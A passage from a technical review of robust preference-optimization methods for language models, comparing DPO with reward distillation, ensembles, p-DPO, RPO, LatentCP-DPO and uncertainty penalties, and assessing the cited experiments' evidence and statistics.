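The seven training sets are not evenly spread around the truth, because the oracle prefers the longer summary in 61% of all pairs. If only length mattered and the longer summary won a share $s$ of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would give it a fixed reward bonus of $\log(s/(1-s))$, which is 0.45 at 61%.

| Longer summary wins in the training set | Bonus implied by the training set | Error relative to the oracle |
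|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.83 |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.29 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.45 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Selecting pairs by whether the longer summary won shifts the length bonus by the errors shown in the last column, even in a logistic model that also accounts for quality.

Training sets below 50% push the policy toward shorter summaries, although the oracle prefers longer ones. Sets above 60% push it toward longer summaries too strongly. The "balanced" set at 50% slightly understates the oracle's preference for longer summaries, and the set at 60% is nearly a fair sample.

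### Distillation beat DPO on skewed data

Every method improved considerably on the starting policy, which the oracle scored at about −1. The ranking of the methods depended on the training set.

| Longer summary wins in | Best method | Significant differences from DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | Generally e-DPO | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all better (p < 0.01) |
| 60% | None singled out | None reported |
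| 70% and 80% | d-DPO | d-DPO better (p < 0.01) |

The first row covers 24 comparisons (three methods, two baselines and four training sets), so luck in the choice of test posts is not a plausible explanation. At 60%, where the data are nearly fair, Fisch and colleagues report no significant advantage for any method. They plot the rewards but don't list them, and the p-values don't measure the size of the gains.

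The p-values come from Wald tests, which compare a difference in average reward with its standard error. The tests cover the comparisons with DPO and IPO but not the comparison of e-DPO with d-DPO, so the evidence here that distillation beats DPO is stronger than the evidence that an ensemble beats a single reward model.

The error bars reflect only the limited number of test summaries, not the variation from retraining the same method with a different random seed. In pilot studies, results changed little with the seed, but Fisch and colleagues didn't check this across all methods because of the computation required. Six methods, seven training sets and seven values of the tuned setting make 294 training runs. At about 890 chip-hours each, repeating them all with one more seed would take another 260,000 chip-hours.

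### What distillation contributed

d-DPO trains its single reward model on the same skewed pairs as DPO, so its target should contain much the same length error. Its advantage must come from somewhere else, and the comparison with IPO helps to locate it. IPO also has a finite target, but its target gap is the same for every pair. d-DPO uses a larger gap where the reward model finds a clear difference and a smaller one where it doesn't. Since d-DPO beat IPO in six of the seven settings, a finite target can't be the whole explanation. The gaps supplied by the reward model must also help.

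The results for p-DPO fit this account. It brought no benefit over the distillation methods, although its KL term does give it a finite optimum. In a simplified analysis that estimates the KL term on the preference data, Fisch and colleagues show that the best implicit reward gap for p-DPO is

$$\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma} - 1\right)$$

for every pair, whatever the responses. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the gap is 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence in each label. The experiments estimated the KL term on the reference policy's outputs instead, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But DPO, IPO and p-DPO all treat each label as equally strong evidence, and all three lack the graded targets that the distillation methods share.

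IPO's equal targets can conflict, but only when the same responses appear in several pairs. Suppose annotators prefer B to A and C to B. If IPO's target log ratio is $t$ for each pair, its solution puts C at a distance of $2t$ above A. Adding a third pair in which C beats A should increase confidence that C is better than A, but IPO's target for this pair is also $t$, so the distance shrinks to $4t/3$. In a small numerical experiment by Fisch and colleagues, adding the third pair visibly compressed IPO's probabilities but made no perceptible difference to those of p-DPO. Reward distillation avoids the conflict in another way, because a reward model's gap between A and C always equals the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C.

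Another possible explanation is that the separate reward model overfits less than DPO does, which could account for much of d-DPO's advantage even without graded targets. Testing this would require a version of IPO that keeps one target size for all pairs but uses the reward model to determine each pair's winner.

### What the KL term contributed

The KL term worked as Fisch and colleagues intended. They trained DPO and d-DPO with and without it on the training set where longer summaries win 40% of the time, and tracked log-probabilities over 5,000 steps. For both methods, the term reduced the decline in the probability of preferred and rejected summaries, even though it was computed on other text. It also kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Distillation alone apparently still lets preferred summaries lose some probability, as one would expect when the training pairs constrain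 only probability ratios.

It is much less clear that this restraint improved the summaries. d-DPO and dp-DPO differ only in the KL term, so comparing them is the cleanest test of pessimism with a single reward model. Both beat the baselines when the data favored short summaries, but Fisch and colleagues report no significant difference between them. When the data favored long summaries, d-DPO was the best method, so the KL term brought no gain there. The term's weight $\gamma$ was also small, at most 0.01, and a larger weight might have helped or hurt more.

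### What the ensemble contributed

dp-DPO and e-DPO have the same loss apart from the number of reward models, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the ensemble. e-DPO generally did better when the data favored short summaries. But its five reward models also had deliberately different length biases, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having several models from the benefit of knowing that length was the problem.

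Fisch and colleagues found that e-DPO policies tend to match reward models with the opposite length bias, both throughout training and in the finished policies. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those models caused the improvement, because the best match on a single example may not be the model that training selected for the whole mini-batch.

As a rough check, the table uses the length bonuses calculated above to estimate the errors of d-DPO and e-DPO relative to the oracle. The estimates assume that d-DPO inherits the bonus of its training set and that e-DPO follows the reward model with the most opposed bias. The table also gives the error from distilling the average of the five reward models.

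| Longer summary wins in the policy's data | d-DPO | e-DPO | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.83 | 0.94 | −0.45 |
| 80% | 0.94 | −1.83 | −0.45 |

The calculation reproduces the observed ranking of e-DPO and d-DPO. On this account, e-DPO won in the hard settings because the oracle favors long summaries. If the oracle favored short ones, the pattern would probably reverse.

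The average of the five models would have a smaller error than either method in both rows, because the models' biases cancel out. Fisch and colleagues did not test distilling the average. This is the most important missing comparison, since averaging uses the same five models without taking the worst case. If it did as well as e-DPO, the gain would come from the rebalanced data and not from pessimism.

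Plain DPO could use the same knowledge about length. In the hardest training set, the longer summary wins about 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs. Keeping all of these and 4,000 of the others would give 10,000 pairs in which the longer summary wins 60% of the time, close to the oracle's rate. DPO trained on this subset would have less data but almost no length bias, and it would need no reward models. Without this baseline, it is hard to recommend e-DPO to someone who already knows which bias to correct.

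### How far the simulated oracle can be trusted

The simulation favors reward models in at least one respect, because the oracle apparently started from PaLM 2 XS, as all the learned reward models did. A learned reward model can then represent the true reward almost exactly, but a network of this size is unlikely to represent human judgment that well. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem in their own simulation by using an oracle several times larger than any of the reward models trained on its labels.

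The oracle's labels are also more consistent than people's. Disagreement between labels can keep DPO's reward gap finite, so removing it probably makes DPO look somewhat worse than it would with several human labels per pair. But preference datasets often have too few labels per pair for this to matter much.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledged in an early version that they had tested only one dataset and one kind of skew. The policies were small even for 2024, and larger models may depend less on a cue as simple as length.

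### Little difference on ordinary data

The published version added a test without a deliberate bias, on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset of conversations with an assistant. The judge was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger language model from Google.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
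| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Fisch and colleagues describe the improvements as "modest but consistent". This overstates the result for d-DPO, which tied exactly with DPO when the judge compared them directly.

e-DPO leads DPO by 2.8 percentage points, but whether this could be chance depends on the number of prompts, which the paper doesn't report. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 9 points, and it would take about 4,700 prompts to exclude zero. The two methods' win rates against the starting model differ by 1.6 points. For that difference, excluding zero would take about 6,800 prompts if the two results are independent, and fewer if both policies tend to win on the same prompts. Even a real difference of this size would be a small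 gain for training five reward models.

### A later comparison

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses e-DPO and DPO as baselines for its own method, DRDO. DRDO gives the policy a small scoring network, trains this network to match the gaps between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, and adds a separate term that favors the preferred ones. It uses no reference policy.

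The researchers trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o as judge. They used the full data and two subsets of about 10,000 pairs. In one subset, annotators were confident and the two summaries differed a lot, while in the other, annotators were unsure and the summaries were similar. They also trained models on a general instruction dataset and tested them on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

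| Test | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO | DRDO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| News, all training pairs | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| News, clear pairs | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| News, ambiguous pairs | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval | 62.0% | 61.6% |

Nath and colleagues didn't compare e-DPO with DPO directly, but DRDO beat both by nearly the same margins, which suggests that e-DPO and DPO were about equally good. e-DPO did slightly better than DPO against human-written summaries, which won 54.4% of the time against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO. With about 990 judgments for each method, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time if the two sets of judgments were independent. Such indirect comparisons are also unreliable, because DRDO beat e-DPO in almost four out of five direct comparisons but did only 1.6 percentage points better than e-DPO against human summaries.

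Nath and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection, a lemma stating that e-DPO drives probability ratios to infinity just as DPO does. The proof reuses a step from the analysis of DPO that doesn't apply to e-DPO. They assume that the true reward is finite, and the distillation loss they analyze then has its minimum at a finite ratio. When annotators find two responses equally good, the reward gap is close to zero, so the policy should keep roughly the reference policy's odds between them.

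Their experiments did not replicate the length test. They didn't skew the data by length, and their version of e-DPO used three reward models that differed only in the random initial weights of the scoring layer. The worst case among such similar models differs little from any one of them, so a result close to DPO's is unsurprising. It doesn't contradict the gains Fisch and colleagues found with deliberately varied models.

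## Worst cases over all rewards that fit the preference data

e-DPO takes the worst case only over reward models that someone has trained. Many other rewards are compatible with the preference data, and a family can include all of them, without an ensemble, if it limits how badly a reward may fit the labels.

### p-DPO: every reward that fits almost as well as the best

Fisch and colleagues define such a family through p-DPO, which adds their forward KL term to the ordinary DPO loss:

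$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pdpo}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a policy's DPO loss also measures how well that reward fits the labels. The family contains all rewards whose loss is within $\lambda$ of the lowest possible one:

$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma = \Big\{ r_\pi : \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \le \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi') + \lambda \Big\}.$$

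By the same argument as in Proposition 4, for every $\gamma$ above zero there is some $\lambda$ for which the trained policy has the lowest forward KL among the optimal policies for these rewards. For example, with one pair and one label, the lowest possible loss is zero, so $\lambda = 0.01$ allows every reward gap of 4.6 or more. p-DPO stops at a gap of 4.6, while DPO keeps increasing the gap toward infinity, even though this lowers the loss by only another 0.01.

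This family also avoids the flaw in Theorem 2. The DPO loss is convex in the reward gaps, so any weighted average of two members fits the data at least as well as the worse of the two and therefore also belongs to the family. If there are finitely many possible responses and training can reach every policy, the max and min can be exchanged, and p-DPO solves the worst-case problem over its family exactly.

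### Where p-DPO stops

To find the optimum, Fisch and colleagues estimate the KL term on the preference data. Apart from a constant, a pair with implicit reward gap $g$ then contributes

$$-\log \sigma(g) - \gamma\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Now hold the preferred response's probability fixed and raise $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ by a small amount $\delta$. The gap shrinks by $\beta\delta$, which raises the DPO term by $\beta\,\sigma(-g)\,\delta$, while the other term falls by $\gamma\delta$. The two effects balance when

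$$\sigma(-g) = \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \log(\alpha - 1).$$

This is Proposition 5. The policy fits each label as if it had a $1/\alpha$ chance of being wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, $\alpha$ is 10, which corresponds to 90% confidence in every label and a gap of 2.2. The optimum is finite but hardly conservative, because the policy must still shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

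The formula estimates the KL term on the preference data. It also adds the two log-probabilities instead of averaging them as a KL would, and it treats the probabilities as freely adjustable while keeping one of them fixed. For $\alpha$ below 2 it gives a negative gap, which would favor the rejected response, something the exact loss never does.

The exact solution is easy to find when only two responses exist and the reference policy is uniform. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the best gap is $\log 201 \approx 5.3$, compared with 4.6 from the formula. If each response has its own adjustable probability, responses that appear in no pair affect only the KL term of the exact loss, so at the optimum they keep exactly their reference probabilities. The probability lost by the rejected response can then go only to other responses in the data. Real networks share parameters between responses,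 so this holds only approximately for them.

### Adding implied comparisons

For a single pair, IPO and p-DPO have the same optimum if IPO's target log ratio $t$ equals $\log(\alpha-1)/\beta$. Their optima differ when comparisons overlap, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. Proposition 7 extends that example to a chain of $n$ responses, each better than the one before, with a reference policy that gives them equal probability. If the data contain only neighboring pairs, IPO's log ratio between the last and first responses is $(n-1)t$.

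Adding all the implied comparisons gives every pair the same target $t$. There are $n-i$ pairs that lie $i$ steps apart, so the spacing $s$ between neighbors minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (n-i)\,(i s - t)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{2t}{n}.$$

The ends are now $2(n-1)t/n$ apart. With ten responses, the distance drops from $9t$ to $1.8t$, even though the new labels agree with the old ones.

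In p-DPO, widening the gap beyond the target doesn't increase the DPO term. At a gap of 9.2, twice the single-pair target of 4.6, the term's slope is about 0.0001, so it barely affects the gap. The KL term opposes the widening, but in the estimate above its pull stays constant, whereas the pull of IPO's squared error grows with the overshoot. This explains why the implied comparison made no perceptible difference to p-DPO in the three-response experiment, which covered $\beta$ from 1 to 30 and $\alpha$ from 5 to 1,000.

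Robustness to redundant labels is a real advantage over IPO, but in the summarization test p-DPO brought no benefit over reward distillation.

### A price for fitting the labels badly

Liu and colleagues put a price on misfit instead of a limit. In their max-min problem, an adversary may choose any reward $r$ in a broad class but pays for every label that the reward explains badly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r}\; \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}.$$

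Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline policy and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual maximum-likelihood loss of a reward model. When $\eta$ is near zero, the adversary has to choose the reward that fits best. When $\eta$ is large, the adversary benefits from ignoring labels to lower the policy's advantage.

Suppose the baseline produces two responses equally often, one label favors the first, and the policy always gives the first. The policy's advantage over the baseline is half the reward gap $\Delta$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the adversary minimizes $0.1\Delta - \log\sigma(\Delta)$. Minimizing the label's loss alone would send $\Delta$ to infinity, but the sum is smallest when $\sigma(-\Delta) = 0.1$, which gives $\Delta \approx 2.2$.

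### How the adversary becomes a supervised loss

The derivation follows the proof of Theorem 2, with the label loss carried along. Exchanging the max and the min, under the conditions on the reward class described earlier, and inserting the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for each reward leaves

$$\min_{r}\; \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}.$$

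Writing the reward in terms of $\pi_r$ again cancels the $\log Z_r$ terms, so the square brackets become $-\beta\log \pi_r$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the reward. The label loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ becomes the DPO loss of $\pi_r$. Since the problem now depends on the reward only through its optimal policy, training can search over policies directly:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \Big\}.$$

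Liu and colleagues call this combination of the DPO loss and a supervised loss on the baseline's responses regularized preference optimization (RPO).

If the baseline is the reference policy, the supervised term equals the forward KL up to a constant, and RPO is the same as p-DPO with $\gamma = \eta\beta$ and $\eta = 1/\alpha$. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's responses as a possible baseline, but their experiments use the preferred responses in the data. Using the preferred responses requires no extra computation, because DPO already computes the policy's log-probabilities for them.

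### Imitating preferred responses leaves the gap unlimited

Liu and colleagues illustrate RPO on their poster with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one label, which ranks A above B. The table adds the exact solution with the reference policy as baseline, for $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
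| One of DPO's optimal policies | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reference policy as baseline (p-DPO) | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Preferred response as baseline (RPO) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DPO can leave half the probability on the worst response and end up with lower reward than the reference policy. Both supervised terms prevent this. RPO's version does best here because the label is correct and A happens to be the best response.

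However, RPO still pushes the rejected response's probability to zero, so its implicit reward gap is as unlimited as DPO's. If the policy and the baseline both always give A, the policy has no advantage under any reward, so the adversary gains nothing by shrinking the gap. RPO would then fit a mistaken label just as strongly as DPO. The theory caps the gap by limiting every reward to a range from 0 to some maximum, but the training loss has no such cap.

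RPO changes the direction of each update. DPO raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-g)$. RPO adds an imitation term that increases only the preferred response's weight, by $\eta\beta$. This term exceeds the DPO weight once $\sigma(-g)$ falls below $\eta$, which happens when the gap $g$ passes $\log(1/\eta - 1)$, the same gap at which p-DPO would stop. With the experimental value $\eta = 0.005$, this gap is 5.3.

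### Gains over DPO

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, using both DPO and RPO with the same settings. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers on 150 held-out prompts for each model. RPO's answers won 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With 150 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result rules out that the two methods perform equally well.

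RPO also did better on most of the benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the win rate against GPT-4, here adjusted for answer length. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
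| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Gemma | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Science questions (ARC), easy, Gemma | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Science questions (ARC), hard, Gemma | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Python programming (MBPP), Gemma | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

The mathematics, science and programming results come from a variant that divides the supervised loss by response length and weights it by 0.2. The clearest improvement is in mathematics, where RPO gained 4.5 points and DPO gained none.

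The training configuration lists a single random seed, and small differences in setup can matter more than the choice of method. The Mistral recipe follows that of a publicly released DPO model, which scored 13.2% on AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues' own DPO run scored 21.2%, and the 8-point gap between the two DPO models is almost four times RPO's gain.

RPO also kept the log-probability of preferred responses notably higher during training, as expected, because it trains on that quantity directly. The gains could therefore come from extra training on preferred responses rather than from pessimism. Running RPO with the reference policy's responses as the baseline would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a run.

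### LatentCP-DPO: finding the pairs that the data can decide

p-DPO and RPO treat every pair alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, a separate project from RPO, first ask which pairs the labels can settle. They use conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of outcomes that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. For pairs, the procedure is:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labeled pairs.
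2. Take the remaining labeled pairs as the calibration set, and compute the probability that the pilot's implicit rewards give to each actual label.
3. Choose a miss rate $m_{\text{label}}$ and find the probability that all but roughly this share of the calibration labels reach. This is the threshold.
4. For each new pair, which needs no label, keep every outcome whose probability under the pilot reaches the threshold. These outcomes form the conformal prediction set.
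5. Convert the prediction set into a set of plausible reward gaps.
6. Train the final policy on the new pairs to have the highest expected log-likelihood in the worst case over the plausible gaps.

For example, with nine calibration labels and a miss rate of 0.1, the threshold is the lowest of the nine probabilities. Suppose that is 0.3. If the pilot assigns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 to the two outcomes of a new pair, only the first reaches the threshold and the pair is decided. If it assigns 0.6 and 0.4, both reach the threshold and the pair is undecided. If the threshold is above 0.5, it may be too high for either outcome of a close pair, and the method also treats such a pair as undecided.

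A new pair's label falls in its prediction set with probability at least $1 - m_{\text{label}}$ if the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

The conversion in step 5 needs a second, larger miss rate $m_{\text{gap}}$ for the true reward gaps. Let $\varepsilon = m_{\text{label}}/m_{\text{gap}}$. A reward gap counts as plausible if, under the Bradley-Terry model, the label falls in the prediction set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The ratio comes from averaging. If labels miss their sets 10% of the time overall, at most half of all pairs can have more than a 20% chance of missing, so $m_{\text{label}} = 0.1$ and $m_{\text{gap}} = 0.5$ give $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

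For a decided pair, a reward gap $\Delta$ in favor of the decided outcome is plausible if $\sigma(\Delta) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. The smallest plausible gap is therefore $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 1.39 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and there is no upper limit. For an undecided pair, every gap is plausible.

### The penalty on positive gaps

Let $q$ be the probability of the decided outcome under some plausible gap, and let $g$ be the policy's implicit reward gap in favor of that outcome. Because $\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g) = g$, the policy's expected log-likelihood is

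$$q \log\sigma(g) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-g) = \log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\,g.$$

The plausible gaps allow $q$ to lie anywhere from $1-\varepsilon$ up to 1. If $g$ is positive, the worst case is $q = 1-\varepsilon$. If $g$ is negative, the worst case is the limit $q = 1$, and the last term disappears. With the sign reversed to give a loss, the result is

$$-\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon \max(g, 0).$$

This is the DPO loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the positive part of the gap. For positive $g$ the slope is $\varepsilon - \sigma(-g)$, so when $\varepsilon$ is below one half the minimum is at

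$$\sigma(-g) = \varepsilon, \qquad g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The policy's gap is therefore the smallest in the family. If $\varepsilon$ is at least one half, the penalty outweighs the label and the best gap is zero.

For an undecided pair, $q$ can be anything between 0 and 1, and the worst case puts all the probability on the outcome to which the policy assigns lower probability. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(-|g|)$, which is smallest at $g = 0$, where the policy has the same odds between the two responses as the reference policy. An undecided pair therefore pulls the policy back toward the reference. The same happens with a family that contains a reward and its negative.

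### The resemblance to label smoothing

Label smoothing is a long-established technique for classifiers that trains on softened labels. Applied to DPO, it treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g) = -\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon g.$$

For positive gaps, this equals the LatentCP-DPO loss on a decided pair. For negative gaps, LatentCP-DPO keeps the full push of DPO, while smoothing weakens it a little. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, smoothing has the same effect as the two dissenters among ten annotators in the example near the start and gives the same best gap of 1.39.

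The simplified form of p-DPO is also label smoothing. When the preferred response's probability is fixed, $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l \mid x)$ equals $g/\alpha$ plus a constant. So $\varepsilon$ is $1/\alpha$, and $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ becomes $\log(\alpha-1)$.

| Method | Loss on one pair, up to a constant | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(g)$ | Infinite |
| RPO with preferred responses | $-\log\sigma(g) - \eta\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$ | Infinite |
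| Label smoothing | $-\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon g$ | $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ |
| p-DPO, simplified | $-\log\sigma(g) + g/\alpha$ | $\log(\alpha-1)$ |
| LatentCP-DPO, decided pair | $-\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\max(g,0)$ | $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon < 1/2$ |
| LatentCP-DPO, undecided pair | $-\log\sigma(-\lvert g\rvert)$ | 0 |

The conformal step therefore only sorts pairs into decided and undecided. It doesn't estimate $\varepsilon$, which is a ratio of two numbers that the developer picks, and all decided pairs get the same target. With a threshold of 0.3 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the final policy's target is 80% confidence whether the pilot's confidence was 71% or 99%. In the first case, the target is higher than the pilot's confidence, although it is meant to be pessimistic. Reward distillation preserves such differences in preference strength, which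 probably contributed to its lead over IPO.

Calibration also can't correct a bias shared by all the labels. If annotators throughout the sample favored long answers, the calibration labels would have the same bias as the pilot.

### Tests on rankings

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran their main test on rankings instead of pairs. They used Nectar, a public dataset in which each prompt has several ranked responses, and kept six responses per prompt, which allows 720 rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each one as a sequence of choices, first the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The worst case no longer has a simple formula, so they approximate it with an iterative algorithm.

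They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds. To compare methods, they built a new conformal prediction set around each trained policy and counted how many rankings the set had to include to contain the true one at a requested rate. A smaller set means the policy's implicit rewards are more informative. Averaged over 50 rates from 75% to 95%, LatentCP-DPO needed 372 rankings and DPO needed 383, so LatentCP-DPO needed 2.78% fewer. An uninformative policy would need about 612. LatentCP-DPO ranked 66.6% of individual pairs correctly, and DPO ranked 66.5% correctly.

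LatentCP-DPO produced the smallest sets of six methods at 49 of the 50 rates, and smaller sets than DPO on two Llama models. The improvement is consistent but small, and set size measures how well a policy predicts rankings, not the quality of its responses.

The prediction sets used in training were also vague. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how often all the rankings in a set agreed on the order of at least one pair of responses. They agreed for only 0.15% of prompts at a label miss rate of 0.01, and for 28% at a rate of 0.28. The main experiment used a rate of 0.20, so for most prompts the rankings in the set didn't all agree on the order of any pair.

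In a simulation, Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the conformal family with an unrestricted one, in which the worst case could be any distribution over rankings. They assigned known rewards to the responses for eight Nectar prompts and chose among 21 candidate policies. The policy chosen with the conformal family ranked 81% of pairs correctly, while the one chosen with the unrestricted family ranked 50% correctly, the same as guessing. Fisch and colleagues warned of this danger with overly rich families.

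Another simulation held the pilot and calibration data fixed and increased the number of unlabeled pairs. The shortfall in KL-regularized reward fell from 0.00057 with 128 pairs to 0.000027 with about a million. Almost all of the remaining shortfall was bias caused by the pessimism, and more unlabeled pairs can't remove it. The bias was tiny in this example, but its size depends on how good the prediction sets are.

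### Response quality and noisy labels

To test the writing itself, Liu, Xu and colleagues had the Qwen3-8B policies answer 128 Nectar prompts and scored the answers with ArmoRM, a public reward model. The overall score was 0.1247 for LatentCP-DPO and 0.1238 for DPO. The largest difference on a single quality was in instruction following, 0.817 against 0.812. They describe LatentCP-DPO's scores as "slightly higher" but give no margins of error, and with so few prompts, the results don't show that its answers were better.

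The experiment on pairs used a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, trained on human preferences from the HelpSteer2 dataset. With $\varepsilon = 0.13$, a target confidence of 87%, LatentCP-DPO ranked 59.7% of 1,200 test pairs correctly, compared with 58.4% for DPO, a difference of about 16 pairs. In a separate sweep of targets from 97% down to 53%, accuracy stayed between 59.4% and 60.6% and was highest at 53%. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher implicit reward, so it is weak evidence of whether the gaps between rewards are the right size.

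The strongest result comes from training with noisy labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels at random, except in the test set, and averaged the results over eight seeds.

| | After 4 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, loss on noisy training labels | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| DPO, loss on clean test labels | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| DPO, test accuracy | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| LatentCP-DPO, loss on clean test labels | 0.679 | 0.679 |
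| LatentCP-DPO, test accuracy | About 57.4% | About 57.4% |

DPO clearly overoptimized, since its training loss fell by two thirds while its test loss rose above 0.693, the loss from giving every pair even odds. LatentCP-DPO's test loss held steady. But the two methods had nearly the same test loss after four passes, so stopping DPO then would have avoided most of the increase.

In this test $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, the same as the share of flipped labels. DPO with ordinary label smoothing at 0.2 would also have had a finite target of 80% confidence, without a pilot policy or calibration set. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared LatentCP-DPO only with plain DPO here, so whether the conformal step improves on label smoothing remains unknown.

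## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

A simpler alternative to conformal sets is to give each response its own interval of plausible rewards. The worst case is then the estimated reward minus the interval's radius, so a response with a wider interval needs a higher estimate to score as well. Since 2024, researchers have added such penalties to the DPO loss and to already trained DPO policies.

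### From an interval to a penalty

Let $r(x,y)$ be the estimated reward and $u(x,y) \ge 0$ its uncertainty. A reward $r'$ counts as plausible if it stays within $u(x,y)$ of the estimate for every response. The opponent can then choose each response's reward separately to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r'(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r'(x,y).$$

Probabilities are never negative, so the sum is smallest when every reward is at the bottom of its interval. This is true for any policy, and the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so

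$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r'} \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r'] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \max_{\pi} \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary KL-regularized objective for the lowered reward $r - u$, and its solution is

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - u(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

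Suppose two responses have estimated rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, with uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.1. The reference policy gives them equal probabilities, and $\beta = 0.5$. Without a penalty, the odds in favor of the first response are $e^{0.2/0.5} = 1.49$, so its probability is 60%. Subtracting the uncertainties lowers the rewards to 0.4 and 0.9. The odds become $e^{-0.5/0.5} = 0.37$, and the first response's probability falls to 27%. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses a similar pair to argue against DPO and standard reinforcement learning, which both favor the riskier response because its estimated reward is slightly higher.

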